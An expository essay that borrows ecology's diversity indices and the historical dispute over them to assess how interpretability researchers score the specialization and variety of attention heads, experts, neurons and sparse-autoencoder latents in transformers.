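# Measuring functional variety among neural network components: what ecology's diversity indices teach

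## Neural components and ecology's argument over diversity

The functional variety of a neural network is the extent to which its parts do different jobs. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, often try to quantify that variety by scoring the parts for how specialized or diverse they are, usually with an entropy or an average similarity. Ecologists have long had the same task with species, such as measuring the diversity of a pond from a count of what lives in it. Since the 1940s they have proposed dozens of indices and argued at length about what such numbers leave out. Much of their work applies to any collection that can be sorted into types, including the parts of a network.

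### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the stream as a shared channel that each layer reads from and adds its output to. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls it an "information highway". A standard layer makes two additions, first from its attention heads and then from a block of neurons. Because layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the starting values plus everything added so far, which lets researchers work out what each part contributed.

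An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights that sum to one over the positions it can read from. It uses these weights to average information from those positions, then writes the result into the stream. Each layer runs many heads in parallel. GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, has 1,200 heads across all its layers.

A neuron works on one position at a time. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes that sum through a nonlinear function, which in the original design turns negative values into zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, sets how strongly the neuron writes its fixed pattern back into the stream.

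Many recent models replace the single block of neurons with several parallel blocks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to a few of them. The layer's output is the sum of those experts' outputs, weighted by the router's scores. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) explains that such a model scales more efficiently than one that uses all its parts for every token, because each expert is active for only a fraction of the tokens.

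Heads, neurons and experts are parts of a network's architecture. Neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so researchers added another unit, the feature. A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to some concept. The usual explanation for neurons' mixed responses is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share them. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis and cite work in which neurons with mixed responses arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

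To pull the shared features apart, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network, on the activity at one place in the model. Its first half turns that activity, a list of numbers, into a list several times longer in which nearly every entry is zero. Its second half rebuilds the original list from the few nonzero entries. Each entry of the long list is called a latent. To find out what a latent stands for, researchers look at the texts that activate it most.

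Latents are less well defined as units than heads. The researcher chooses how many there are. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, between 10 and 50 per cent of them hardly ever activate, and others duplicate one another. Barez and colleagues also report that two training runs differing only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their latents. From here on, "component" means any head, neuron, expert or latent.

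### What a variety score is for

One use is finding parts that a model could do without. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, attached an on–off gate to every head of GPT-2-XL, left the rest of the model unchanged, and trained the gates to close as many heads as possible without hurting prediction on a set of Wikipedia text. The gates closed 729 of the 1,200 heads, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell slightly from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing 729 heads at random instead gave an average perplexity of 146.82 over five tries. So the model could do without most of its heads on this task, but it mattered a great deal which ones were removed. Gates trained on a different task, predicting the last word of a passage, closed a different set of 558 heads.

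Measuring each attention head's importance separately is not enough to decide which heads to keep. If two heads do the same job, removing either one does little harm to the model's performance, but removing both may do a lot, and separate scores don't capture this difference. Livertovsky, Somin and Singer (2026) make this criticism of earlier pruning methods in *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers*. Their method groups heads that behave alike and keeps the most important head from each group, which amounts to deliberately preserving variety.

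Specialization is a second reason to measure variety. Lasy and colleagues found more support for the view that each expert handles a scattered set of narrow features than for the common view that each handles a single subject. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) used latents to describe what each expert does and found that about half of the latents an expert dominates belong to that expert alone. An expert can therefore cover many things and still differ from its neighbours. Researchers also want to know when this specialization appears. Barez and colleagues devote a chapter of their survey to learning dynamics, including how features form, consolidate and drift. Computing a variety score at successive training checkpoints would be one way to track how specialization develops.

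Variety in a dictionary of latents is at best a partial guide to variety in the model. Ten thousand labelled latents could do ten thousand different jobs, or a few hundred jobs many times over, and they could also leave out much of what the model does. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on an 18-layer transformer in which researchers replaced all the neuron blocks with reconstructions built from sparse features. The altered model's top prediction agreed with the original's on only about half of the prompts.

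### Abundance, richness and evenness

Ecologists start with a list of the species at a site and a count for each. A species' abundance is its count divided by the total, so the abundances sum to one. *Ecological Diversity* (2018), a review of diversity indices, notes that abundance can also be a share of biomass rather than of individuals. Richness is the number of species present, whatever their abundance. Evenness is how equally the total is divided among them.

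Richness, the number of species, is the easiest measure of diversity to understand, but it can badly mislead. Leinster (2020) points out in *Entropy and diversity* that there are eight species of great ape, but 99.99 per cent of living individuals are human, so for some purposes it is more accurate to say that there is effectively one species. Most indices are meant to avoid this problem by combining richness with evenness, which is how equally individuals are spread across species.

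Shannon entropy is the average uncertainty about the type of a random draw. Newman and Peres-Neto, in *From metrics to meaning*, explain it with a coin. The surprise of an outcome is minus the logarithm of its probability. With a fair coin and logarithms to base two, heads and tails each carry a surprise of 1 bit. With a coin that lands heads seven times in eight, heads carries about 0.19 bits and tails 3. Entropy is the average of these surprises, each weighted by how often it occurs, which comes to 1 bit for the fair coin and about 0.54 for the biased one. For a community with abundances p the formula is

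H = −Σ p ln p

where Σ means a sum over all types, and the natural logarithm ln changes only the units.

The Gini–Simpson index is the probability that two random draws are of different types. The chance that both draws land on a type with abundance p is p², so the index is

1 − Σ p²

if the first draw goes back before the second.

Take a layer with four experts and 1,000 tokens, and suppose for simplicity that the router sends each token to one expert.

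| Expert | Tokens | p | −ln p | p × (−ln p) | p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 0.7 | 0.357 | 0.250 | 0.49 |
| B | 100 | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.230 | 0.01 |
| C | 100 | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.230 | 0.01 |
| D | 100 | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.230 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1.0 | | 0.940 | 0.52 |

Richness is 4, Shannon entropy is 0.94 and the Gini–Simpson index is 1 − 0.52 = 0.48. If the router had spread the tokens equally, richness would still be 4, but Shannon entropy would be 1.39 and the Gini–Simpson index 0.75, the maximum values for four types.

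### The dispute

Shannon devised the formula for messages, where the types are letters or words. *The Introduction of Entropy and Information Methods to Ecology by Ramon Margalef* (Sherwin and Prat i Fornells, 2019) traces how ecology adopted it. Margalef, a Spanish ecologist who studied plankton, wanted an index that reflected both the number of species and their abundances and depended little on sample size. In 1956 Margalef tried a closely related formula, and in 1957 proposed the formula itself in a Spanish paper, which was republished in English a year later. Shannon's formula became the most frequently used index that takes abundance into account. Many other indices appeared during the 1960s.

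In 1971 Hurlbert argued in *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity* that "species diversity" had become a nonconcept and that ecologists should drop it. They had used the term in so many senses, Hurlbert wrote, that it now meant only "something to do with community structure".

Part of the case was that indices disagree about which community is more diverse. The same disagreement appears when the four experts above are compared with a second layer that splits its tokens equally between two experts. Shannon entropy ranks the four-expert layer as more diverse, 0.94 to 0.69, while the Gini–Simpson index ranks it as less diverse, 0.48 to 0.50. Hurlbert compared a community of six species of nearly equal abundance with one of 91 species, in which a single species held 40 per cent of the individuals, and reported a similar reversal between Shannon entropy and the reciprocal of Σp², which always ranks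 communities in the same order as Gini–Simpson. Hurlbert's table gives the reciprocal as 5.98 for the first community and 5.00 for the second, but the second figure is an arithmetic error. The listed abundances make it about 6.10, so the two indices agree in this example. The reversal does occur if the dominant species holds 45 per cent.

Hurlbert thought the disagreement arose because nobody had defined diversity exactly. An index that combines richness with evenness has to set how much each counts, and without such a definition there was no objective way to do that. Each index was supported by "at least one person's intuition" and little else.

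The other criticism was of the use of information theory in particular. Ecologists were reporting diversity in bits per individual, but no one had explained what a bit per individual meant for the organisms, and an analogy between animals in a wood and letters on a page did not explain it. Of these criticisms, this one probably applies most directly to neural networks, where entropy is just as easy to compute and it is often just as unclear what a higher value implies for the model's behaviour.

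Hurlbert wanted ecologists to keep calculating, but to choose quantities with a plain interpretation. One proposal was the probability that two individuals meeting at random belong to different species, which equals the Gini–Simpson index apart from a small correction for finite numbers. This probability is useful because ecologists have reason to care about encounters between species, such as a fox eating a woodchuck. Another proposal was the expected number of species in a sample of fixed size.

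Hill's *Diversity and evenness* (1973) supplied the first part of the reply by showing that the number of species, Shannon entropy and Simpson's index belong to one continuous family. Each yields an estimate of the effective number of species, meaning the number of equally abundant species that would give the same index value. The estimates differ only in how much they count rarer species. Jost's *Entropy and diversity* (2006) then answered Hurlbert by name, arguing that diversity is a sound concept but that ecologists had confused it with the indices, much as if an engineer put a sphere's radius into an equation that called for its volume. A community of 16 equally common species ought to be twice as diverse as a community of eight, but their Shannon entropies are 4 bits and 3 bits. Converting these entropies to effective numbers of species gives 16 and 8, which restores the expected ratio.

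Effective numbers deal well with the complaint about units, because an ecologist can picture a number of species more easily than bits per individual. They help less with the complaint about rankings. The four-expert layer has an effective number of 2.56 by Shannon entropy and 1.92 by Gini–Simpson, while the two-expert layer scores 2 on both, so the order still flips. Hill and Jost explained that the flip occurs because the two indices treat rare types differently, so choosing an index means taking a position on how much rare types should count.

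Not all ecologists accept effective numbers as the right measure for every question. Ricotta and Feoli (2024), in *Hill numbers everywhere*, argue that if the process under study is nonlinear, a sixth species may well matter more than a five-hundred-and-first, and an index that rises by one for each added species does not reflect that difference. Newman and Peres-Neto go further and argue that mathematics cannot end the argument, because each index carries a judgement about what is worth valuing. That seems right for conservation, but for a network the judgement is usually narrower, since someone pruning heads or auditing latents has a purpose that can rule out some indices.

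Diversity measures have also proliferated in language processing research. Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, examined recent papers with "diverse" or "diversity" in the title and found about 80 measures under more than 100 names, with the choice of measure rarely justified. They recommend that the field start from a shared vocabulary in which elements fall into categories, as specimens fall into species. The table below applies this vocabulary to three kinds of component. The match is loose in places. For example, a router commonly sends a token to several experts, whereas a specimen belongs to only one species.

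| Ecology | Experts | Attention heads | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species (the type) | One expert | A class of heads with the same function | One latent |
| Individual (what is counted) | One token sent to an expert | One head | One activation of a latent on a token |
| Site (where the count is made) | One layer, on one body of text | One layer | One body of text |

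## What current specialization scores measure

Research on attention heads has the same surplus of measures that Estève and colleagues found in language processing, and it uses terms just as loosely. Papers from 2025 and 2026 use "specialization" for at least three different properties. Kattamuri, Fartale and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, count a head as specialized if it concentrates its attention on a few tokens. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, use the word for how much heads differ from one another. *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) scores the heads of image models by how well their attention separates foreground from background. The meaning of "diversity" varies as much. The Head Diversity Index in *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* (2026) is computed from the model's trained weights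 alone, while *HydraHead* (2026) measures "functional diversity" by comparing the heads' outputs.

### Attention entropy

Many of these scores start from attention entropy, the Shannon entropy of one head's attention weights over the tokens it can attend to. Ecologists use the same formula, here with tokens as the types and the head's weights at one position as the abundances. Researchers usually average the entropy over positions to get one number per head.

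A head that puts all its weight on one token has an entropy of 0. A head that spreads its weight evenly over N tokens has an entropy of ln N, the highest possible value. Because that maximum grows with the length of the text, several papers divide by it:

normalized entropy = average over positions of (−Σ a ln a) / ln N

where a is the weight on each visible token. The result runs from 0 to 1.

*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) used this version on two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, which learn to predict hidden amino acids much as a text model predicts words. The study examined how the models fill in an amino acid inside a segment that occurs twice in the same protein. It used entropy and several other features to sort the heads that mattered for this task into three groups. Fixed-offset heads always read from the same distance away. Induction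 heads find the other copy of the segment and read the matching amino acid. The remaining heads favour particular amino acids.

| Group | Heads in ESM-3 | Mean entropy, ESM-3 | Mean entropy, ESM-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-offset | 99 | 0.324 | 0.306 |
| Induction | 7 | 0.537 | 0.503 |
| Amino-acid-biased | 43 | 0.765 | 0.706 |

In a protein of 200 amino acids, the ESM-3 averages correspond to even attention over about 6, 17 and 58 positions. Entropy therefore helps distinguish kinds of head, and it takes little extra computation because the model already computes the attention weights. But the induction heads fall in the middle, so treating lower entropy as greater specialization would rank them as less specialized than the fixed-offset heads, even though induction heads had the strongest influence on the prediction. A score built to detect induction separated them far more clearly. In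 ESM-3, it was 0.650 for induction heads and 0.026 and 0.045 for the other two groups.

Entropy also doesn't measure where a head attends. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, note that a low-entropy head in an image model could be focusing on a neighbouring patch or a distant one. They therefore report the average distance between patches alongside the entropy.

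The more serious problem for measuring variety is that attention entropy describes how broadly a single head attends. Averaging it over many heads gives their typical breadth but doesn't measure how they differ. Suppose all twelve heads in a layer put their full weight on the first token. Each has an entropy of 0, so a score that equates low entropy with specialization would be at its maximum, even though the twelve attention patterns are identical. The score would be the same if each head put its full weight on a different token, because all twelve entropies would still be 0.

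Some real models come fairly close to this. Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, found that in four BLOOM models, 31 to 44 per cent of heads put more than half their attention on the first token, and most of those heads put more than 80 per cent there. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, suggest that this happens in other models because a head's weights have to sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant to it, and the marker at the start of every text is a harmless place to put them.

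Sok and colleagues removed heads one at a time from three models, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing a head that attended mainly to the first token barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Such heads have low attention entropy, so the heads that look most specialized by entropy can be among those whose removal affects accuracy least.

Schallon disagrees that such heads are spare capacity and attributes them to a fault in how BLOOM handles position, but "specialized" describes them poorly on either account. Resetting and retraining these heads in one model raised the number of healthy heads from 242 to 379 out of 384. Perplexity improved on the training text, from 16.99 to 15.10, but worsened on a separate set of prompts, from 21.45 to 28.76, so the evidence that this helped is mixed.

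An average over heads can also hide a change in a few of them. Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, tracked the heads that pass information between the 16 frames of a video while a video-generating model trained. Their score is one minus normalized entropy, so it rises as attention becomes more concentrated. In one run, 16 heads rose from 0.258 to 0.488 while the mean over all 448 heads fell from 0.252 to 0.110. Some of the heads that became concentrated attended to their own frame and others to adjacent frames. The score does not register this difference, which Ha and colleagues found by inspecting the attention maps.

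Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, report the opposite pattern, in which entropy changes little between blocks of the network but the targets of attention change substantially. They studied transformers that make predictions about rows of a table by attending to other rows. Average entropy stayed at 81 to 95 per cent of its maximum, so the blocks looked similar by this measure. But the five rows that received the most attention were mostly different from one block to the next, with an overlap of only 0.10 to 0.19, where 1 means identical sets. Because attention was so even, the top five rows may hold little of the total weight, so the blocks may differ less than the overlap suggests.

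### RADAR's fixed cut-offs

Kattamuri and colleagues built RADAR to detect whether a model recalls an answer or works it out. Recall on a test question can be a sign that the test was in the training data. They extracted 37 features from the internal activity of DialoGPT-medium, an older conversational model, and trained classifiers on them. Several features depend on attention entropy without dividing by its maximum. One is the number of heads with an entropy below 1.5. Another is a specialization score,

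1 − H / 3.0

where H is the mean attention entropy over all heads.

A fixed divisor of 3 works only while entropy stays below 3, the entropy of even attention over about 20 tokens. Even attention over 100 tokens has an entropy of 4.61, which gives a score of −0.54, and a negative specialization score is hard to interpret.

The cut-off of 1.5 has the reverse problem on short prompts. In DialoGPT a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token can attend to one token and the second to two. If H is an average over positions, a head that spreads its attention evenly still scores below 1.5 on any prompt of nine tokens or fewer. One of the recall prompts, "The capital of France is", has five tokens, so every head would count as specialized. The corresponding reasoning prompt, "If X is the capital of France, then X is", has eleven.

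The paper's formula sums the entropies of all positions instead of averaging them, which makes prompt length matter even more. The highest possible total is 4.8 for the five-token prompt and 17.5 for the eleven-token one. Whether the entropies are summed or averaged, some of the apparent difference between recall and reasoning could be due to prompt length.

Kattamuri and colleagues also derive a "factual" score and a "reasoning" score from the same mean entropy:

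| Mean entropy H | "Specialization", 1 − H/3 | "Factual", about 1/H | "Reasoning", H/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4.61 | −0.54 | 0.22 | 1.54 |

The first and last scores always sum to one. If recall prompts have high specialization, high factual activation and low reasoning activation, these three results are the same finding.

Other features are named after experiments but calculated from entropy without running them. "Ablation robustness", which should measure how well a model works after losing a component, is 1 − H/5. "Activation patching effect" is the mean entropy divided by 10, whereas actual activation patching replaces a component's activity with its activity from another run and observes the effect. Kattamuri and colleagues state in their appendix that these are stand-ins. The stand-ins fit together poorly, because the count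 of "critical components" is the number of low-entropy heads. Lower entropy therefore tends to increase both the number of critical components and the score for robustness to losing components.

RADAR's main result still holds. It classified 93 of 100 test prompts correctly, and a classifier only needs features that differ between the two groups, whatever the reason. But those differences could come from shorter prompts, which weakens the explanation that recall relies on specialized heads.

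### Scores that compare heads

HeadDiv, short for head diversity, compares heads directly. Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, devised it as one of eight indicators for language models in which they had replaced standard attention with simpler mechanisms. For each pair of positions in a text, they take the weight that every head in the layer gives to that pair and compute the standard deviation across heads. HeadDiv is the average over all pairs:

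HeadDiv = 2 / (L(L + 1)) × Σ std(A₁, …, Aₙ)

where L is the length of the text, A₁ to Aₙ are the n heads' weights for one pair, and L(L + 1)/2 is the number of pairs in which a token can attend to itself or an earlier token.

Kerce and Fox take each head's average attention pattern over a set of texts and compare the patterns two at a time. Their specialization score is

1 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(aᵢ, aⱼ))

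where aᵢ and aⱼ are the average patterns of two different heads, and the sum covers every ordered pair. The cosine is 1 for patterns of the same shape and 0 for patterns with no tokens in common, so the score runs from 0 for identical heads to 1 for heads that never overlap.

The table shows both scores and the two entropy scores for three imaginary layers of twelve heads. For simplicity, it covers a single position that can attend to 100 tokens.

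| Layer | Normalized entropy | 1 − H/3 | HeadDiv | Pairwise distinctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads on the first token | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each head on a different token | 0 | 1 | 0.033 | 1 |
| All heads spread evenly | 1 | −0.54 | 0 | 0 |

The entropy scores are the same for the first two layers, and the comparative scores are the same for the first and last, so telling all three layers apart requires one score of each kind.

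A layer with no overlap has a HeadDiv of only 0.033 because most of the 100 tokens get no weight from any head, and those zeros pull down the average. With 1,000 tokens, the same arrangement would score 0.0033. Xue and colleagues rescale HeadDiv by its minimum and maximum, which helps within their experiment but makes the values hard to compare with anyone else's.

Both comparative scores also depend on how concentrated each head's weight is. If every head in the middle row spread half its weight evenly over all 100 tokens, HeadDiv would drop by half, although each of the twelve heads would still give the most weight to a different token. Xue and colleagues suggest that a higher HeadDiv indicates "better use of the multi-head mechanism", but one of their models is a counterexample. This model, which used a mechanism that never compares pairs of tokens, had high HeadDiv and very low entropy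 because most of its heads concentrated on a few tokens in the middle of the text. Its average accuracy on seven language tasks was 39.3 per cent, compared with 39.9 for random guessing and 51.9 for standard attention.

The same dependence makes Kerce and Fox's main result on heads difficult to interpret. They trained small language models with between 4 and 16 heads per layer at a fixed total width. With more heads, distinctness rose from 0.42 to 0.85, mean entropy fell from 3.2 to 2.1, and the loss on held-out text improved slightly, from 2.86 to 2.80. They conclude that increasing the number of heads made them more specialized.

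Narrower heads overlap less even by chance, though. If two heads each spread their attention evenly over 50 random tokens out of 100, their average cosine similarity is 0.5. With five random tokens each, it is 0.05. Narrowing alone would then raise the score from 0.5 to 0.95, even if the heads had no tendency to divide up the work. It is unclear how much of the reported rise comes from narrowing. Shuffling each head's pattern and recomputing the score would give a chance baseline for heads of the same breadth.

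Averaging over texts before comparing heads can also remove real differences. Suppose that in one text head A attends to the third token and head B to the seventh, and in the next text they swap. Their average patterns are identical and their distinctness is 0, even though they didn't attend to the same token in either text. Comparing the heads within each text and then averaging the results would avoid this.

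### A useful predictor that does not measure variety

The best case for head entropies comes from a task that has nothing to do with variety. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, use them to predict whether a model's answer is correct. For each head they compute

1 − exp(−H₂), where H₂ = −ln Σ p²

and p is the head's attention weight on each token. The exponential undoes the logarithm, so the formula reduces to 1 − Σ p², the Gini–Simpson index with tokens as the types.

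Ostmeier and colleagues chose the index because it also measures how easily a small change in a head's raw scores would shift its attention. They reasoned that training should have settled the attention behind well-learned facts, and that an answer produced with unsettled attention is more likely to be wrong. A head computes a raw score for every token and then converts the scores into weights. When a token's raw score changes slightly, its weight p changes at a rate of p(1 − p). Adding up these rates over all tokens gives 1 − Σ p², which is the index.

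They tested the first half of this idea on five checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, using 1,000 trivia questions. On the questions where the model improved most between checkpoints, the index fell slightly but consistently more than on the rest, by about 0.0035. They acknowledge that how far training would move a head depends on the size of the training signal that reaches it as well as on the index.

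The plain average over all heads, with no fitting, predicts fairly well whether an answer is correct. Its mean AUROC was 0.736 across five models and five sets of questions, compared with 0.685 for the next-best method that needed no training. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing would give 0.5. The average adds less than 1 per cent to the computation needed to generate the answer. Results varied by model, and on Llama-3.1-8B the entropy of the model's output probabilities worked better.

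This predictor would give the best possible score both to the layer whose twelve heads all attend to the first token and to the layer whose heads each attend to a different token. That may not matter for predicting correctness, but it means that a high AUROC is no evidence that head entropy measures functional variety.

### Four questions to choose between

Before picking a formula, a researcher has to decide which of four questions to answer: how broad one component is, how evenly the network uses its components, how much the components differ, or whether some could replace others.

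Measuring breadth requires data on only one component at a time, and normalized attention entropy is a reasonable measure of it for attention heads. It suits studies of when heads become focused during training, such as the one by Ha and colleagues. However, it measures breadth only over tokens, so a head that attends to one token at a time scores as narrow even though it can still be active in text on every subject.

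None of the scores above measures evenness of use. For experts, it can be calculated directly from token counts. Every head runs on every token, so heads need another weight, such as the size of each head's output. Pomerants and colleagues computed this size relative to the total update at the same position. In ESM-3, the induction heads averaged 0.462 and the amino-acid-biased heads 0.193, so counting every head equally would hide a large difference in use.

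Measuring how distinct components are requires comparing them in pairs or comparing each one with the group. HeadDiv and the Dual-Stream score both do this, and *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) does it by comparing the average entropy of individual heads with the entropy of their pooled attention. Researchers also have to specify what kind of difference they are measuring. Attention patterns show where a head reads but not what it writes. Two heads can take different information from the same token, or write much the same thing after reading different tokens.

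Pruning depends on knowing which components are redundant, and similarity scores can only suggest this. The direct test is to remove components and measure the loss in performance. Removing them one at a time is not enough, because a duplicate can compensate for the missing component, as Livertovsky and colleagues argued. Heads that attend to the first token show the limits of single removals. Sok and colleagues found that removing any one of these heads had little effect, and pruning 12.5 per cent of Gemma-3-4B by this criterion lowered its average accuracy on eight tasks only from 0.648 to 0.641. At 25 per cent, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 0.673 to 0.631, and its perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55.

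## Choosing what to count and how to weight it

A researcher who has settled on one of these questions still has to decide what the types are and what share of the total to assign each one before computing an index. Either decision can change the result more than the choice of formula does.

The simplest types to count are the parts that the architecture already separates, such as heads and experts, because their boundaries are undisputed. But a count of experts measures functional variety only if each expert has roughly one function, and researchers disagree about whether they do.

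### Whether an expert is one type

Lasy and colleagues tested this in two open models, OLMoE-1B-7B and gpt-oss-20b. For each expert, they found the 20 latents that best predicted when the router would choose it. A language model described each latent, and the researchers grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert devoted to a single subject should have all 20 latents in one cluster. Twenty latents scattered at random over 50 equal clusters would occupy about 16.6 of them. The experts averaged 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. One expert responded both to preprocessor directives in C and C++ and to spices and herbs.

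These figures depend on how finely the clusters divide the subjects. The random figure also assumes equal-sized clusters. Unequal clusters would lower it, so the experts may be closer to random than the comparison suggests. Either way, the experts are far from specializing in one subject each.

Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Second, training usually penalizes uneven use of experts, so if a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts to satisfy the penalty.

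*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) defends the expert as a unit. It argues that each expert performs one narrow operation, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, rather than covering a subject. Herbst, Wermter and Lee had a language model write a one-sentence label for each of several hundred experts, based on the 20 passages in which the expert contributed most. A second model then used the label to pick out new passages that activated the expert. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

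When Lasy and colleagues ran this labelling method on their own examples, it scored 0.31 on OLMoE and 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b. These scores are not directly comparable with the original ones because the tests had different shares of positive passages. A model that always answered "yes" would have scored 0.67 on the original test, where half the passages were positive, but 0.26 on the later one, where 15 per cent were.

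Part of the disagreement is about which tokens should count. Herbst and colleagues looked at the passages where an expert's output was largest, while Lasy and colleagues looked at what leads the router to choose the expert. An expert could make its largest contributions in LaTeX and still handle assorted other text, so whether it looks like one type depends partly on how a researcher weights its activity.

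Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a smaller unit, the individual neurons inside the experts, in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. They sorted text into nine groups by subject and format, and for each group picked the most important 6.25 per cent of neurons in every layer. Across six models, two samples from the same group shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, while samples from different groups shared 15 to 24 per cent. The neurons for one group tended to be concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also held neurons for other groups. Measuring whole experts can therefore obscure specialization by subject that is clear among their neurons.

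The choice of unit also affects what a study of training would find. Zhou and colleagues compared neighbouring checkpoints during pre-training, the main phase of training. The ranking of neurons by importance kept changing, with median correlations between 0.84 and 0.94, while the ranking of experts was comparatively stable. A diversity score computed over experts could stay flat while the importance ranking of the neurons inside them was still changing.

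### Heads with several jobs

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for viewing what an attention head does across a wide range of text. The paper applies it to an early head in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model. Previous work had identified this head as part of the mechanism that tracks the width of a line of text, but it turned out to have three unrelated behaviours. It attends from one line break to the previous one, from the second half of a long word to the first, and between the two pieces of a year such as 1776, which the model reads as 1 and 776. The head's internal activity also fell into three separate clusters.

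A second head, by contrast, seemed to have one general job, which is to find content that the model has marked as relevant and copy it. Earlier work had found the head selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, and the other things it did on broader text looked like cases of the same job. Luger and colleagues are not fully convinced, because they checked only a handful of examples and have no description of the job precise enough to test.

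A label taken from one task can therefore miss a head's other jobs, or describe its only job too narrowly. Several heads might also share one job. Luger and colleagues suspect that this happens but know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

One alternative is to group heads into functional classes and count the classes. *HydraHead* cites an analysis of GPT-2 small in which 26 heads that work together on one grammatical task fall into seven classes. Counting classes rather than heads as types reduces richness from 26 to 7. But classes based on one task may not apply to another. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found some "general-purpose" heads that help a translation model with several relations between words, and such heads would belong to more than one class.

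### Microbes without species

Microbiologists have a similar problem, because they have isolated and classified only a fraction of microbial species and do not agree on what a microbial species is. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, allow a type to be any biologically meaningful unit, and show how to measure diversity without sorting microbes into types at all. Their method is to draw two microbes at random, score the similarity of their DNA from 0 to 1, repeat this many times, and divide one by the average score to get the diversity. If microbes of the same species always scored 1 and those of different species always scored 0, this would equal 1/Σp², the effective number that corresponds to the Gini–Simpson index.

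They applied a version of this approach to gut microbes from a lean child and an overweight mother. When they treated different DNA sequences as having nothing in common, which person had the more diverse microbes depended on how much weight they gave to rare types. When they included genetic similarity, the child's microbes were more diverse whatever that weight was.

Interpretability researchers could do the same with heads, by drawing pairs at random and comparing their outputs. They would have to choose a measure of similarity instead of a set of boundaries. Leinster and Cobbold accept that diversity then depends on which characteristics the user cares about, and consider this an advantage. Using similarity also makes the result less sensitive to arbitrary decisions such as splitting one type in two.

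The purpose of a study can often determine which type to count. Someone who plans to delete whole experts should count experts, because those are the units being removed, however many jobs each one does. Someone who wants to know how many different jobs a layer performs should count functional classes or latents, and expect the answer to depend on how they define the classes.

### Equal weights, frequency and strength

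The simplest measure of abundance gives every component the same weight. If each component is also its own type, the result is uninformative, because any layer of n components gets the maximum score whatever the components do. Equal weights become useful once components are grouped into classes, when a class's share is the proportion of components that belong to it.

Firing frequency is the proportion of inputs on which a component is active. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) measured it for latents and found it very uneven. In a typical autoencoder only 0.02 to 0.04 per cent of latents fired on more than 90 per cent of inputs, but in the most extreme one 10.18 per cent did. An expert fires when the router selects it. Heads never switch off, so they would need a threshold for counting as active, such as a minimum output size. Several components can fire on the same token, so the frequencies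 can add up to more than 1, and dividing each by their sum turns them into shares.

How often each expert is used depends partly on the training penalty for uneven use. Equal shares may show only that the penalty worked, not that the experts have different functions. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) notes that use remains highly uneven despite the penalty, so the shares still carry some information.

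Summed activation measures strength as well as frequency, but a neuron's raw activation is an unreliable unit. Doubling the activation and halving the pattern the neuron writes into the residual stream leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but doubles the neuron's weight in the index. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by multiplying each neuron's activation by the size of the pattern it writes and by the router's weight for its expert. Herbst and colleagues weight whole experts by the size of their output because an expert that the router selects may still write almost nothing.

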